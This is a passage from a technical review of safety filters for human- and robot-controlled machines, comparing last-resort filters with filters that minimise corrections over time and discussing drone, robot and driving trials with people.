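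In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that every undesired equilibrium of a safety filter lies on the boundary of the safe set, at a point where the correction cancels the motion that the command would cause. The locations of these equilibria do not depend on the choice of barrier function or on how fast the margin is allowed to shrink. Making the margin shrink more slowly lets the machine approach the obstacle more gently, but it still gets stuck in the same place.

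For machines whose state has two variables, they also show that a bounded obstacle normally has an odd number of undesired equilibria, of which just over half are saddle points. A machine near a saddle point will usually drift away. The round obstacle has three undesired equilibria: a stable one to the north and a saddle point 66 degrees around the obstacle from it on each side. In other cases, a filter can send a machine into an endless loop or let it move away without limit, although designers can sometimes prevent this by tuning the filter. Retuning the command won't always help. Mestres and colleagues describe an irregularly shaped obstacle for which every command that would otherwise reach the goal leaves at least one stable point where the machine gets stuck.

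As a remedy, Reis and colleagues rotate the goal-seeking part of their controller as the machine nears the obstacle, so that the pull towards the goal never lines up with the push away from the obstacle. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the possible resting points of the combined controller and offers a modified program. Both methods assume that the designer knows the controller's goal. With a person at the controls, the filter would have to estimate the goal and steer towards it, changing the present command more than safety requires.

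These results also assume that the command follows a fixed rule. A driver who stops in front of an obstacle will normally steer round it, so the correction may last only a second or two. It could last much longer if the driver cannot see the obstacle or has controls too coarse to steer with. If there is no way round, every safe filter must keep correcting for as long as the driver keeps commanding motion towards the obstacle, whichever objective it uses.

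### The case for considering only the present

A filter that halts at an obstacle at least lets the person decide whether to go left, go right or stay put. A filter that steers round the obstacle to reduce its total correction makes that decision for them, and may take them somewhere they don't want to go. For example, someone driving a camera robot up to a shelf may want to stop there.

The main argument for minimising only the present correction is that the filter needs no forecast of the person. Aubin and Frankowska defended their rule on similar grounds, arguing that optimal control requires information about the future that nobody in an economy has. A filter without a forecast also works equally well for a novice and an expert, and for tasks its designer never considered.

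Last-resort and one-step predictive filters also have the advantage of leaving safe commands unchanged, where a safe command is one that leaves the machine within the set the filter protects. If every command is safe, the total correction is therefore zero, the minimum possible. A filter that counts future corrections achieves this only if its forecast doesn't wrongly predict a need for correction. In the car example, it would have to predict at 100 metres that the driver would brake at 50.

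The barrier filter loses part of this advantage because it also corrects the cart operator who was going to stop a metre from the wall, but its corrections are smoother.

If a filter also has a hard safety limit, a wrong forecast need not make the machine unsafe, but it may lead the filter to make unnecessary corrections. The filter that Autenrieb and colleagues built around a learned cost-to-go has such a limit.

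## Filters that minimise corrections summed over time: methods, simulations and robot trials

A filter that minimises the summed correction has to estimate the cost-to-go J(x), the smallest total correction still needed from state x onwards. Some filters plan several steps ahead every time they run, and others use a neural network trained beforehand.

### What a correction now saves later

The earlier equation for J(x), which takes the minimum over safe inputs of the present squared correction plus the cost-to-go of the next state, is a Bellman equation. Such equations are the central tool of dynamic programming, which solves a long chain of decisions by working backwards from the end. Because J(x) is a minimum, every safe input u satisfies

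‖u − u_human(x)‖² + J(next state) − J(x) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the *Bellman residual*, the amount by which an input raises the lowest total still achievable. It is zero for the best input.

Adding up the residuals along a trajectory gives the price of short-sightedness. The J terms in the middle cancel, which leaves

summed correction = J(first state) − J(last state) + sum of the residuals.

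If the trajectory ends in a state that needs no further correction, J(last state) is zero, and the filter's total exceeds the smallest possible total by the sum of its residuals. A least-change filter ignores these residuals. When it passes a command unchanged, its correction is zero, so the residual equals the rise in the cost-to-go.

For the car heading for a wall with a driver who does nothing, J = 4v³/(9d) at speed v and distance d, provided the brakes are strong enough. If the filter brakes at a, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at rate a, so J changes at the rate 4v⁴/(9d²) − 4v²a/(3d). Adding the squared correction a² gives a perfect square:

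residual per second = (a − 2v²/(3d))².

The best braking is therefore 2v²/(3d), or 2.67 m/s² at 20 m/s and 100 metres from the wall. Braking harder or more softly raises the total correction above its minimum at a rate equal to the square of the difference. A filter that lets the car coast at 100 metres adds 2.67² = 7.1 per second, and the rate climbs as the car nears the wall. The steady filter adds only 0.44 per second, or 4.4 over its ten seconds, because it brakes at 2 m/s² while the best braking for its speed and distance is always 2.67 m/s².

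Engineers can rarely calculate the cost-to-go J exactly for a real machine, because the tables grow too large, as they do for the viability kernel. J has the further difficulty that it depends on the person's future commands, whereas the kernel depends only on the machine and its constraints.

### Planning several steps ahead

The multi-step filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues extends the one-step predictive filter, which minimises only the first correction. Before each search for a safe path, the multi-step filter simulates the unfiltered controller for M steps on a model of the machine and records the commands. It then picks the safe path with the smallest weighted sum of squared corrections over those M steps.

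In their tests the weighted sum was

‖u_0 − u_human,0‖² + 0.85 ‖u_1 − u_human,1‖² + … + 0.85^(M−1) ‖u_{M−1} − u_human,M−1‖².

With M = 10, the last correction counts 23% as much as the first. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest choosing weights that reflect the forecast's accuracy, which is limited because the simulation contains no filter. Once the filter corrects a command, the machine departs from the simulated path, and the controller may then issue different commands from those forecast. Repeating the simulation at every step keeps this error small.

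Minimising the sum of corrections over time does not weaken the safety guarantee. After the filter applies the first input of a safe plan, the rest of that plan, followed by one more step inside the terminal set, is also a safe plan. This holds whatever the filter minimises, as long as its model error stays within a known bound.

The team tested the filter on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. The controller commanded the drone to swing 1.5 metres to either side of its starting point every ten seconds, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres of that point and below 0.5 m/s. The target was therefore out of bounds two-thirds of the time. Each command was a position for the drone to move to, so the corrections are in metres. The filter planned ten steps ahead at 25 steps a second, so even the longest setting, M = 10, summed corrections over only 0.4 seconds. The results are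 averages over five flights per filter.

| | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of corrections (m) | 2.96 | 2.89 | 2.51 | 2.03 |
| Largest correction (m) | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Steps corrected, out of 497 | 76 | 81 | 175 | 194 |
| Rate of change of the input (m/s) | 30.3 | 23.2 | 13.7 | 6.2 |

The magnitude in the first row is the square root of the summed squares. It fell from 2.96 to 2.03, so the summed squares roughly halved, from 8.8 to 4.1. The drone also chattered less near the boundary, swinging back and forth by an average of 16.3 centimetres with M = 1 and 3.6 centimetres with M = 10.

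However, the filter with M = 10 changed the command in 39% of the steps, compared with 15% for M = 1. A step counted as corrected if the change was at least a tenth the size of the applied input. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not report the total of the unsquared corrections. If all the counted corrections in a flight had been the same size, that total would have been about 26 metres with M = 1 and 28 metres with M = 10. The longer horizon may therefore not have reduced this total, which is what the ideal filter of Wabersich and colleagues minimises.

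A simpler remedy for chattering is to penalise changes in the input directly, as an earlier filter for miniature racing cars did. On the drone, a one-step filter with this penalty corrected 299 of the 497 steps, with a magnitude of 2.67 metres. The multi-step filter with M = 10 did better on both measures. The penalty also leads to needless corrections. In a simulation with a rapidly alternating but safe command, the filter with the penalty changed the command considerably, while the ordinary one-step filter and the multi-step filter did not change it.

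The team also simulated drones and a cart that balances a pole, and reached similar conclusions. On the cart, they ran three controllers, two of which had learned by trial and error, from ten starting states each. Compared with the one-step filter, the multi-step filter cut the magnitude of corrections by up to 25% (44% in summed squares) and the largest correction by up to 52%. Planning took 60% longer with M = 10. The team had picked starting states from which the unfiltered controller would break the constraints at least five times, so these runs give little evidence of how the filters compare when a controller is usually safe.

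### Learning the cost-to-go in advance

Autenrieb and colleagues do most of the calculation before the machine moves. They train a network W(x) to estimate J(x), and at each step their filter solves

minimise ½‖u − u_human‖² + ½λδ²

over the input u and a number δ ≥ 0, subject to

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state)

‖u − u_human‖² + W(next state) − W(present state) ≤ η + δ.

The first constraint is the usual barrier condition, which the filter must always satisfy. The second requires the estimated Bellman residual to stay below a tolerance η. The residual may exceed the tolerance by an amount δ, called the slack, with a penalty set by λ. In the tests, η was 0 and λ was 20.

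In the first step of one simulated flight, the filter alters a permitted command. The drone is at rest 14 metres from its goal, and an obstacle blocks the way about five metres ahead. The controller commands the maximum acceleration of 3.2 m/s² straight towards the goal. This command satisfies the barrier condition, so an ordinary barrier filter would leave it unchanged.

The network estimates the cost-to-go at 89.7. Following the command would raise this by 2.04, and since the correction is zero, the residual is also 2.04. This adds a penalty of ½ × 20 × 2.04² = 41.6 to the filter's objective. The filter changes the command by 0.85 m/s², about a quarter of the command's size. The squared correction is then 0.72, but the estimated cost-to-go falls by 0.70, which leaves a residual of 0.014 (the figures are rounded) and reduces the objective to about 0.36. Compared with following the command,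 the filter adds a squared correction of 0.72 now and lowers the estimated cost-to-go by 2.74.

**An inaccurate network does not remove the safety guarantee.** Because the slack has no upper limit, the filter can choose any input that satisfies the barrier condition, however large the input's estimated residual. The filter therefore has a solution whenever the ordinary barrier filter has one, and every solution satisfies the barrier condition. If the network is badly wrong, the drone may make pointless detours, but it will stay in the safe set. As with any barrier filter, the guarantee assumes that the model of the drone is accurate and that some permitted input always exists.

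**A bound on the total.** Adding up the second constraint over N steps makes the W terms cancel, as the J terms did earlier:

summed correction ≤ W(first state) − W(last state) + Nη + sum of the slacks.

For the flight just described, the slacks came to 10.95 and W was practically zero at the end, so the bound is 89.7 + 10.95 = 100.7. The actual sum was 93.6. An ordinary barrier filter starting from the same point had a sum of 218.0, so the bound proves an improvement. With three separately trained networks, the bound proved an improvement in 100, 99 and 100 of 100 test flights.

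An engineer can calculate this bound only after the flight, because nobody knows the slacks beforehand. Nothing in the theory keeps them small, and Autenrieb and colleagues acknowledge that they have not guaranteed an improvement over the barrier filter. They also show that if the network is never wrong by more than ε, the filter's total exceeds the best possible total by at most 2ε + Nη plus the slacks. The 2ε term does not grow with the length of the flight, but a poor network would probably increase the slacks as well.

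A simpler design would choose the permitted input that minimises ‖u − u_human‖² + W(next state). Its total correction can exceed the minimum by up to 2Nε over N steps, or 180ε over a 90-step flight. The slacks are not bounded in advance, so this does not prove that the more complicated filter is better. The more complicated filter does have the practical advantage of reproducing the ordinary barrier filter exactly whenever that filter's choice has an acceptable residual, while the simpler design might still make a different correction.

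### The results for 100 simulated flights

To train the network, Autenrieb and colleagues had a slow offline solver look for the least intrusive 90-step trajectory from each of thousands of states, given the controller's rule for choosing commands. This produced 7,619 estimates of the cost-to-go. They then flew the simulated drone from 100 new starting points, past two spherical obstacles, with four filters:

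- an ordinary barrier filter;
- a barrier filter that consults a learned estimate of the cost of the flying task, and not of the corrections;
- the learned cost-to-go filter;
- a predictive filter that minimises the summed correction over the next 15 steps, or 2.25 seconds.

All four imposed the same barrier condition with a decay rate of 0.2, so the comparison isolates the effect of the objective, which is unusual in this literature. The largest correction and the smallest clearance in the table come from the single flight described above.

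| Filter | Mean summed correction | Largest correction (m/s²) | Smallest clearance (m) | Mean time per step (ms) | Longest time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 200.5 | 3.7 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Barrier with task cost | 188.8 | 3.6 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Learned cost-to-go | 101.3 | 3.3 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 38 |
| Predictive, 15 steps | 83.8 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 25.0 | 81 |

The learned filter roughly halved the summed correction and did better than the barrier filter from all 100 starting points. Two other networks, trained from different random initial values, gave reductions of 50.6% and 49.2%. Every flight reached the goal safely. For the single flight, the offline solver's best trajectory had a summed correction of 74.4. The barrier filter's sum was 2.9 times as large, the learned filter's 1.26 times and the predictive filter's 1.15 times.

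The estimate of the task's cost reduced the sum of corrections by only 6%. The filter evidently has to predict its own corrections as well as where the drone is going.

The learned filter does less well on peak correction. Its largest correction was only 13% smaller than the barrier filter's, while the predictive filter's was a third smaller. A pilot who objects mainly to large corrections would notice little difference between the barrier filter and the learned one when the correction is at its largest.

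The learned filter's main advantage over the predictive one is speed, but this test did not require that speed. The simulated filter ran once every 150 milliseconds, so even the slowest predictive plan, at 81 milliseconds, would have been ready in time. With a step every 50 milliseconds, only the predictive filter would sometimes have been late.

The predictive filter is more flexible because it replans at every step and, if someone moved an obstacle, would need only the new position. The network has learned the cost-to-go for two particular obstacles, one goal and one controller, which were the same in all the training and test flights. If an obstacle moved, the barrier condition would still protect the drone once engineers had updated it, but the network's cost-to-go estimates could be wrong until they retrained it.

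### Planning time on real robots

Planning time is a serious constraint for walking robots. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. A user steers, a simple rule turns the steering into planned footsteps, and the filter changes the footsteps if the robot would hit or tread on something. The filter simulates the next five footsteps in full physical detail. If it finds no collision, it leaves the plan unchanged. Otherwise, it tries hundreds of alternative sequences and scores each one over all five footsteps, with a learned estimate of what comes afterwards.

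In simulated clutter, this filter had fewer collisions and a smaller cumulative deviation from the planned footsteps than a barrier filter and a reachability filter. However, those two filters modelled the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle, so much of the improvement may come from the better model rather than from planning further ahead. Shirwatkar and colleagues' comparison of two horizons is more informative. A horizon of eight footsteps gave less aggressive corrections than a horizon of six, but each round of planning took about 400 milliseconds instead of 200.

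A slow filter can fail when the danger moves quickly. *Layered Safety* (2026) reports trials in which people rolled up to three dodgeballs at a Go2 at 1 to 1.5 m/s. A predictive filter alone did well on the trial's measure of optimality, but it sometimes failed to avoid the balls because it updated its commands too slowly. A fast filter that reacted in real time was more reliable but less optimal. Combining the two gave the highest success rate in every scenario, and again when the team rolled a yoga ball at a humanoid robot. This suggests that human-controlled machines could also use a slow filter to keep the total correction down, followed by a fast one to avoid dangers the slow one misses.

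### A controller in place of a person

In the drone trial and the 100 simulated flights, the "person" was a fixed rule that always gives the same command in the same state. The multi-step filter runs this rule in simulation, while the learned filter's network already encodes the rule's consequences. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say their forecasting method is unsuitable for a human operator, because the filter cannot obtain the command a person would give in a hypothetical state.

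The controllers also needed correcting every time. In the 100 flights of Autenrieb and colleagues, the straight line from start to goal always passed too close to the first obstacle for the drone to fit. The Crazyflie's target kept leaving the permitted area, and the team started the cart-and-pole runs in states chosen because they led to violations. In the car example, this corresponds to p = 0, where p is the probability that the driver would have braked unaided. Early correction does best in such tests because it can never turn out to be needless.

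The Bellman residual measures the loss when the forecast is wrong. Suppose the driver 100 metres from the wall is going to brake at 50 metres. The true cost-to-go is then zero, so all of the filter's braking is a loss. The tapering filter starts braking at 2.67 m/s², so it loses 7.1 per second. A filter that coasts at the same point while the driver is asleep loses exactly the same amount, so the two mistakes are equally bad at 100 metres, at least in squared braking.

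A filter that forecasts the robot's motion can correct early even if it doesn't minimise the sum of its corrections over time. The robot-arm filter in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* makes the smallest correction at each moment, yet it started correcting up to 2.1 seconds before the arm's closest approach to an obstacle. Its safety margin for each state is the smallest distance to the obstacle along the path the arm would follow without any correction. The filter therefore does nothing if that path passes close to the obstacle but misses it, and begins to correct at once, even from far away, if the path leads into the obstacle.

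In the car example, such a filter would start braking for a sleeping driver as soon as its forecast reached the wall, and would never intervene for a driver who was going to brake at 50 metres. It handles both drivers correctly because the forecast it is given distinguishes them. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the early filters' success comes from the summed objective and how much from a perfect forecast.

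The scoring favours these filters as well. The learned filter and the 15-step predictive filter are designed to minimise the sum of squared corrections, and the main comparison ranks them by that sum. The results show that the methods work as designed, but not that a person would find a flight with a sum of 101 half as intrusive as one with a sum of 200, or less intrusive at all. In the Crazyflie trial, the ranking depends on the measure. The filter with M = 10 had half the one-step filter's sum of squared corrections but corrected two and a half times as many steps.

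### Limiting how often the filter intervenes

The total can also be the number of interventions, regardless of size. This suits a video game, where a button press is either changed or not. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, trained assistants that could override a player's actions in *Lunar Lander*, where the player lands a spacecraft, and in the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* The assistants also intervene to raise the score, so they are not pure safety filters. The players were again simulated. One did nothing, one repeated its previous action 80% of the time, one acted at random 25% of the time, and one only steered left or right towards the landing site.

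The team tried three ways of limiting the interventions.

**A budget** limits how many times the assistant may intervene per game. After that, it has to accept every action. This worked very badly for the player who kept repeating actions, because that player took much longer to finish and the budget had to cover a longer game. A strict budget is also incompatible with a safety guarantee, since a dangerous command may come after the budget has run out.

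With a **fixed penalty**, the assistant loses λ points each time it intervenes. This method gave the best results. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the assistant brought a player who often acted at random close to the best achievable score while overriding 21% of the actions. However, the right λ depends on how the game awards points, so a designer has to understand the scoring system to set it.

With a self-adjusting penalty, the user chooses an acceptable rate of intervention and training adjusts the penalty λ to match. For a rate of 10%, each intervention raises λ by 0.9 units and each step without one lowers it by 0.1 units, so λ holds steady when the assistant intervenes in one step out of ten. These assistants tended to intervene often whatever rate the user had chosen. An assistant will still override an action if the gain in points exceeds the penalty. Tan and colleagues conclude that the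 method is unsuitable for users who want very few interventions.

The same paper tests such an assistant in a small grid game. The player walks towards a goal worth 10 points, past water where stepping in loses 10 points, and each move has a 20% chance of going astray or failing. With a penalty of 3 points per intervention, the assistant intervened only when the player was about to step into the water. As the penalty shrank, it intervened in more places and guided the player to the goal.

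The assistant with the high penalty minimises a total over the whole game, yet it behaves like a last-resort filter. In this game, an override at the water's edge adds no more to the total than one ten steps earlier and works just as well, and if the assistant waits, it may never need to override. For the car, waiting increases the total because a late stop requires hard braking, which the sum squares. A filter that minimises a sum therefore corrects early only if late corrections would be larger or more numerous by the measure it sums.

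Tan and colleagues don't discount future interventions, although learning algorithms usually discount future rewards. Discounting would penalise an intervention less the later it came, and they see no reason to allow more interventions as a game goes on.

Computer scientists have developed a related approach for systems with a finite number of states, and call the filter a *shield*. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) put a shield between a city's traffic-light controller and each junction. At every step the shield incurs one penalty for poor traffic flow, such as an imbalance between the queues, and another for interfering. In the simplest version, the interference penalty is 1 if the shield changes the controller's choice and 0 otherwise. The shield minimises a weighted average of the two penalties over the long run.

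If the need for correction never ends, the sum of corrections is infinite under every safe filter, so it can't be used to rank them. The long-run average stays finite, but it ignores anything temporary. For example, a thousand interventions in the first hour and none afterwards give an average of zero.

Designers of earlier shields of this kind solved a game in which the controller is an adversary that always issues the worst commands for the shield, while chance decides how many cars arrive. This approach needs no forecast of the controller's commands and would suit a test driver who is trying to leave a marked corridor, but it is far too pessimistic for an ordinary driver. Pranger and colleagues instead give each possible next command and traffic state a probability. They start with equal probabilities, count what happens while the system runs, and periodically compute a new shield from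 the updated probabilities. In their simulations, the shields kept traffic moving through the city after an accident had diverted cars onto smaller roads.

Some shields outside control engineering also separate a firm guarantee from an uncertain forecast. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes shields that override some of a classifier's decisions about people to keep the difference in its treatment of two groups within a fixed limit over a given period. Each override carries a penalty, and the shield uses dynamic programming to find the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. As with the summed correction, overriding a decision early may be worthwhile if it makes overrides with large penalties less likely near the end of the period. The calculation depends on a forecast of who will come up for a decision. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that presents the same method,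 a wrong forecast does not affect the fairness guarantee and can only make the total penalty higher than necessary.

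## Trials with people at the controls

Only trials with people can show how intrusive a correction feels, and few of them compare a filter that intervenes early with one that intervenes late. The most informative is a racing trial with 83 drivers.

### A racing trial with two filters

Oh and colleagues, of Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, ran the trial in the simulator *Assetto Corsa*. The participants drove a BMW racing car around the Silverstone circuit, with a slower Mazda to overtake. Whenever the car left the track or hit the Mazda, the simulator put it back on the track at a standstill.

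The drivers were split into three groups with similar experience. Most had ordinary driving experience but no racing experience. One group of 29 had a last-resort filter, another 29 had a filter that acts earlier and stays close to the driver's input, and 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes unaided, then ten minutes with their group's filter, if it had one, and then another five minutes unaided. Before the ten-minute session, the team told all three groups that they might receive help from an AI, because merely expecting help can change how people drive and what they report.

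Both filters relied on the same neural network, which took more than three weeks to train in the simulator. It estimates Q(x, u), the smallest safety margin the car will have if it applies input u in state x and then drives as safely as possible. The value V(x) is the largest Q(x, u) that any input can achieve. The earlier filter looked for the input closest to the driver's that satisfied

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x), with γ = 0.7.

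This is a barrier condition in which γ is the share of the margin that must remain after a step. It equals 1 minus the decay rate, so a γ of 0.7 corresponds to a decay rate of 0.3. At γ = 0 the filter acts only at the boundary, and higher values make it act earlier. A clearer name for γ is the *retained share*.

Searching all possible inputs for the closest safe one gave poor results because the network's estimates contain errors. The filter instead tried 2,000 inputs on the straight line between the driver's input and the last-resort manoeuvre, and applied the one nearest the driver's that met the safety condition. With either filter, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction.

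### What the drivers experienced

The earlier filter changed the driver's input for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its mean correction was smaller (0.184 against 0.305). The largest possible correction on this scale is about 3.5, which would mean completely reversing the steering, throttle and brake at once.

These means include the moments when the filter did nothing, so the filter with the lower mean also had the smaller total unsquared correction over the session. The earlier filter's total was 40% smaller than the last-resort filter's. Its corrections averaged about 0.6 while it was acting, compared with about 1.5 for the last-resort filter.

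After each session, the drivers rated the experience on five-point scales. Those with the earlier filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and they found the drive smoother and more satisfying. In the last-resort group, ratings of control and smoothness both fell between the first session and the second. The simulator's records also showed a smoother drive with the earlier filter, with significantly less jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and smaller jumps in the controls from one step to the next. The drivers sat in a stationary rig, so their ratings reflect how smooth the drive looked and how well the car responded, not how the drive would feel to a passenger.

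The group with no filter reported the most control and the smoothest drive, but its scores were not significantly higher than those of the group with the earlier filter. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not compromise the driver's control or comfort, but the data do not support so strong a claim. With groups of 29 and 25, a trial can reliably detect only differences of at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a moderate loss of felt control.

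Drivers were significantly more satisfied with the earlier filter than with no filter. They evidently didn't mind that it changed their inputs for almost a third of the drive, presumably because it kept them on the track. Drivers with the earlier filter had almost no failures, and significantly fewer than unaided drivers. They also left the track and collided less often than drivers with the last-resort filter, but not significantly so. Collisions did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Safety alone therefore probably doesn't explain why drivers preferred the earlier filter to the last-resort one.

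Some of the other ratings are harder to interpret. Drivers rated the last-resort filter as significantly less predictable than no filter, but their answers to the two questions about predictability were barely consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of whether questions capture the same thing, was 0.175, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The unaided group also rated the trustworthiness and competence of an AI assistant that did not exist. The earlier filter scored significantly higher than this assistant on both, while the last-resort filter did not.

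### Timing or closeness to the driver's input?

The two filters differ in when they act and in whether they take account of the driver's input. If a driver is already braking almost hard enough, the earlier filter adds only the missing braking, while the last-resort filter takes over completely. Drivers may have preferred the earlier filter because it acts sooner, because it stays close to their input, or for both reasons.

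To separate these explanations, a trial would need a late filter that stays close to the driver's input. The condition gives such a filter when the retained share is zero, but no driver in the trial used one. This filter would closely resemble the gentler variant in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*.

Oh and colleagues also tested ten retained shares from 0 to 0.9, for ten minutes each, with a driving program, trained to overtake, in place of a person. As the retained share rose, the drive became smoother but the mean correction grew. Among these filters, which all stayed close to the driver's input, those that acted earlier corrected more in total. The smaller total correction in the human trial therefore probably came from staying close to the driver's input. Acting earlier probably offset part of that reduction while making the drive smoother.

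The choice of 0.7 also reflects a preference for smoothness. The team chose it after trying the filter themselves, then supported it with a score that gives equal weight to the mean correction, the jerk and the jumps in the controls. The last two measure smoothness. A designer who mainly wanted small corrections would have chosen a lower value, with the filter intervening later.

The difference in timing can be small, as the example of the car heading for a wall shows. There, V is the distance from the wall minus the 25-metre stopping distance. The simulator's filters ran 30 times a second, and at 20 m/s the car covers 0.67 metres in one step. With a retained share of 0.7, the filter lets V fall by at most 30% in one step, so it would begin to brake when V falls below 2.2 metres. That is about 27 metres from the wall, which the car reaches a ninth of a second before the last-resort filter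 would brake. The sum of squares would fall only from 160 to about 156, compared with 40 for a steady filter that begins at 100 metres.

The difference on the track may have been larger because the network's estimates are approximate and a racing car can fail in more than one way. But both of these filters act later than the steady filter. Neither minimises the correction summed over the whole trajectory, so the trial provides no evidence about filters that do.

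### Late filters that stay close to the command

In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) tested a filter similar to the one missing from the racing trial. Their 66 participants used a joystick to steer a simulated robot, shown as a small blue circle, past five rectangular obstacles to a series of goals. The joystick set the robot's acceleration, so when participants let go, the robot kept drifting and slowed only gradually.

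At each step, the filter applied the acceleration closest to the joystick command among those that would keep the robot in a protected set. The team had computed this set in pieces, one for each side of each obstacle. The robot could move from one piece to another, so the person could pass an obstacle on either side. The filter had no decay rate and acted only when the joystick command would have taken the robot out of the set at the next step.

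Every participant did the task with and without the filter, in an order that varied between participants. A collision sent the robot back to the last goal it had reached. No collisions occurred with the filter on. Participants reported less mental and physical demand, effort and frustration with the filter, and they felt safer. They also finished faster with it, even after the team removed collision delays from the times without it. One participant described taking shorter and more aggressive routes with the filter on.

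People also agreed more strongly with the statement "The agent accurately followed my actions" when the filter was on, although only the unaided robot followed every action exactly. A person whose robot drifts into a wall and jumps back to the last goal may well feel that it isn't following their actions. The answers may reflect whether the robot did what people intended rather than whether it carried out their commands.

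This result makes it less likely that late correction in itself takes away a person's sense of control. Chaubey and colleagues compared their filter only with no assistance, so the result doesn't show that late correction is as good as early correction. The drifting robot is also hard to control unaided, so almost any competent filter would look good by comparison.

The same is true of an older trial by Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*. Twenty people operated a two-wheeled robot that falls over unless they balance it, and a simulated racing car on a narrow road. Their only goal was to stay safe. Each person made ten attempts with each machine, with and without a filter.

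At every step, the filter tried about 10,000 inputs and predicted what would happen if the person held each one over a short horizon. It discarded the inputs that led to a fall or took the car off the road, then applied the remaining input closest to the person's own. Because people usually vary their input, the filter sometimes rejected inputs that would have been safe if the person had adjusted them in time. It could therefore intervene before the person reached the safety boundary, even though it minimised only the present correction.

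People kept both machines safe significantly more often and for longer with the filter. In a questionnaire at the end, they strongly preferred having it and reported little frustration.

Broad and colleagues also measured how far people's inputs were from the closest safe input, with the filter on and off. For the balancing robot, the average distance was 0.46 without the filter and 0.21 with it. This fits the idea behind the cost-to-go, since a robot that is still nearly upright needs less drastic inputs than one that has begun to fall. For the car, the filter made little difference, with averages of 0.05 and 0.07. The participants were probably more used to controlling cars than balancing robots.

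Some participants drove at the boundary of safety to find out what the filter would do, and a few worked against it. They were much more cautious without the filter. A short trial may therefore record more interventions than the same people would trigger after a month of ordinary use.

### Driving on without the filter

A filter may also affect people after it is switched off. To test this, everyone in the racing trial went back to driving unaided in the last session. Oh and colleagues compared each driver's final lap in the three sessions. The group that never had a filter got faster from session to session. Both groups with filters were fastest in the middle session, then slowed down in the last one and ended up slightly slower than the group that never had a filter.

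One would expect this pattern if drivers had relied on the filter to judge corners and learned less as a result. But none of the differences were significant, and lap time is a rough measure of skill. A driver who leaves the track restarts from a standstill, so a filter that prevents failures improves the lap time even if the driver learns nothing from it.

Chaubey and colleagues found a clearer sign of reliance on the filter. People who had used the filter first took longer to finish the unaided task than people who did that task first, even though they had practised more by then. Practising unaided first made no such difference to times with the filter on.

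An early filter might make reliance worse, because a driver whose car always slows down before the corner never learns where braking has to begin. A last-resort filter at least leaves the approach to the driver. The lap times don't show such a difference, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

Oh and colleagues suggest adding a layer that coaches the driver with cues before the filter needs to act, without touching the controls. The filter would still correct at the same point, but it would not need to if the driver responded to the cues in time.

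### Forces on the steering wheel

Researchers who study steering face a similar choice between intruding on the driver all the time and doing so only when something is going wrong. Their systems, known as haptic guidance, gently turn the steering wheel towards the path they calculate to be best. The driver can feel the force and push back, so haptic guidance is not a safety filter.

*Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015) compared continuous guidance with guidance that begins only when the car exceeds a tolerance limit. It assessed lane keeping, drivers' satisfaction, and aftereffects (changes in steering that persist once the guidance stops). Aftereffects raise the same concern as the last session of the racing trial.

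Continuous guidance is an extreme form of early correction, because it acts even when the car is well inside its lane. Guidance with a tolerance band resembles a filter that waits for a boundary, but the band is usually much narrower than the viability kernel, since a car half a metre from the centre of its lane is rarely beyond recovery. Comparing the two therefore contrasts constant correction with fairly early correction, not with last-resort correction.

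Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, studied three ways for a driver and an automatic system to share control:

- the driver takes over by pressing a button;
- the automatic system takes over when it expects the car to hit an obstacle;
- both have their hands on the wheel, so to speak, and the driver shifts the balance by tensing or relaxing their muscles.

The automatic takeover is closest to a late filter, and the shared wheel to continuous correction. They also differ in who starts the change of control and how the driver learns of it, so a driver might prefer one for reasons unrelated to timing. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is about the debate between the two approaches.

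A designer can also vary the strength of the guidance. The system in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2019) varies it according to how soon the car would cross the lane marking. Unlike distance alone, this measure takes account of the car's motion. A car a metre from the marking may cross it within a second if it is heading towards it, but is in no danger of crossing if it is moving parallel to it.

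*Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control* (2021) reports a simulator trial of steering guidance that adjusted its strength to the activity of the driver's forearm muscles, measured with electrodes. Drivers changed lanes with this guidance, with guidance of fixed strength, and with none, both while attentive and while distracted by a second task. Workload and the risk of leaving the lane were lowest with the adaptive guidance, whether or not drivers were distracted. With the fixed guidance, drivers tended to loosen their grip and let the system steer. The trial was small, and most of the drivers were men.

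That loosened grip makes intrusion harder to measure. When a driver gives way to the guidance, what they ask for and what the car does hardly differ, so the measured correction is small. But the driver may have given way because resisting was tiring, in which case they lost control of the steering without any large correction appearing in the data.

### Timing that depends on the person

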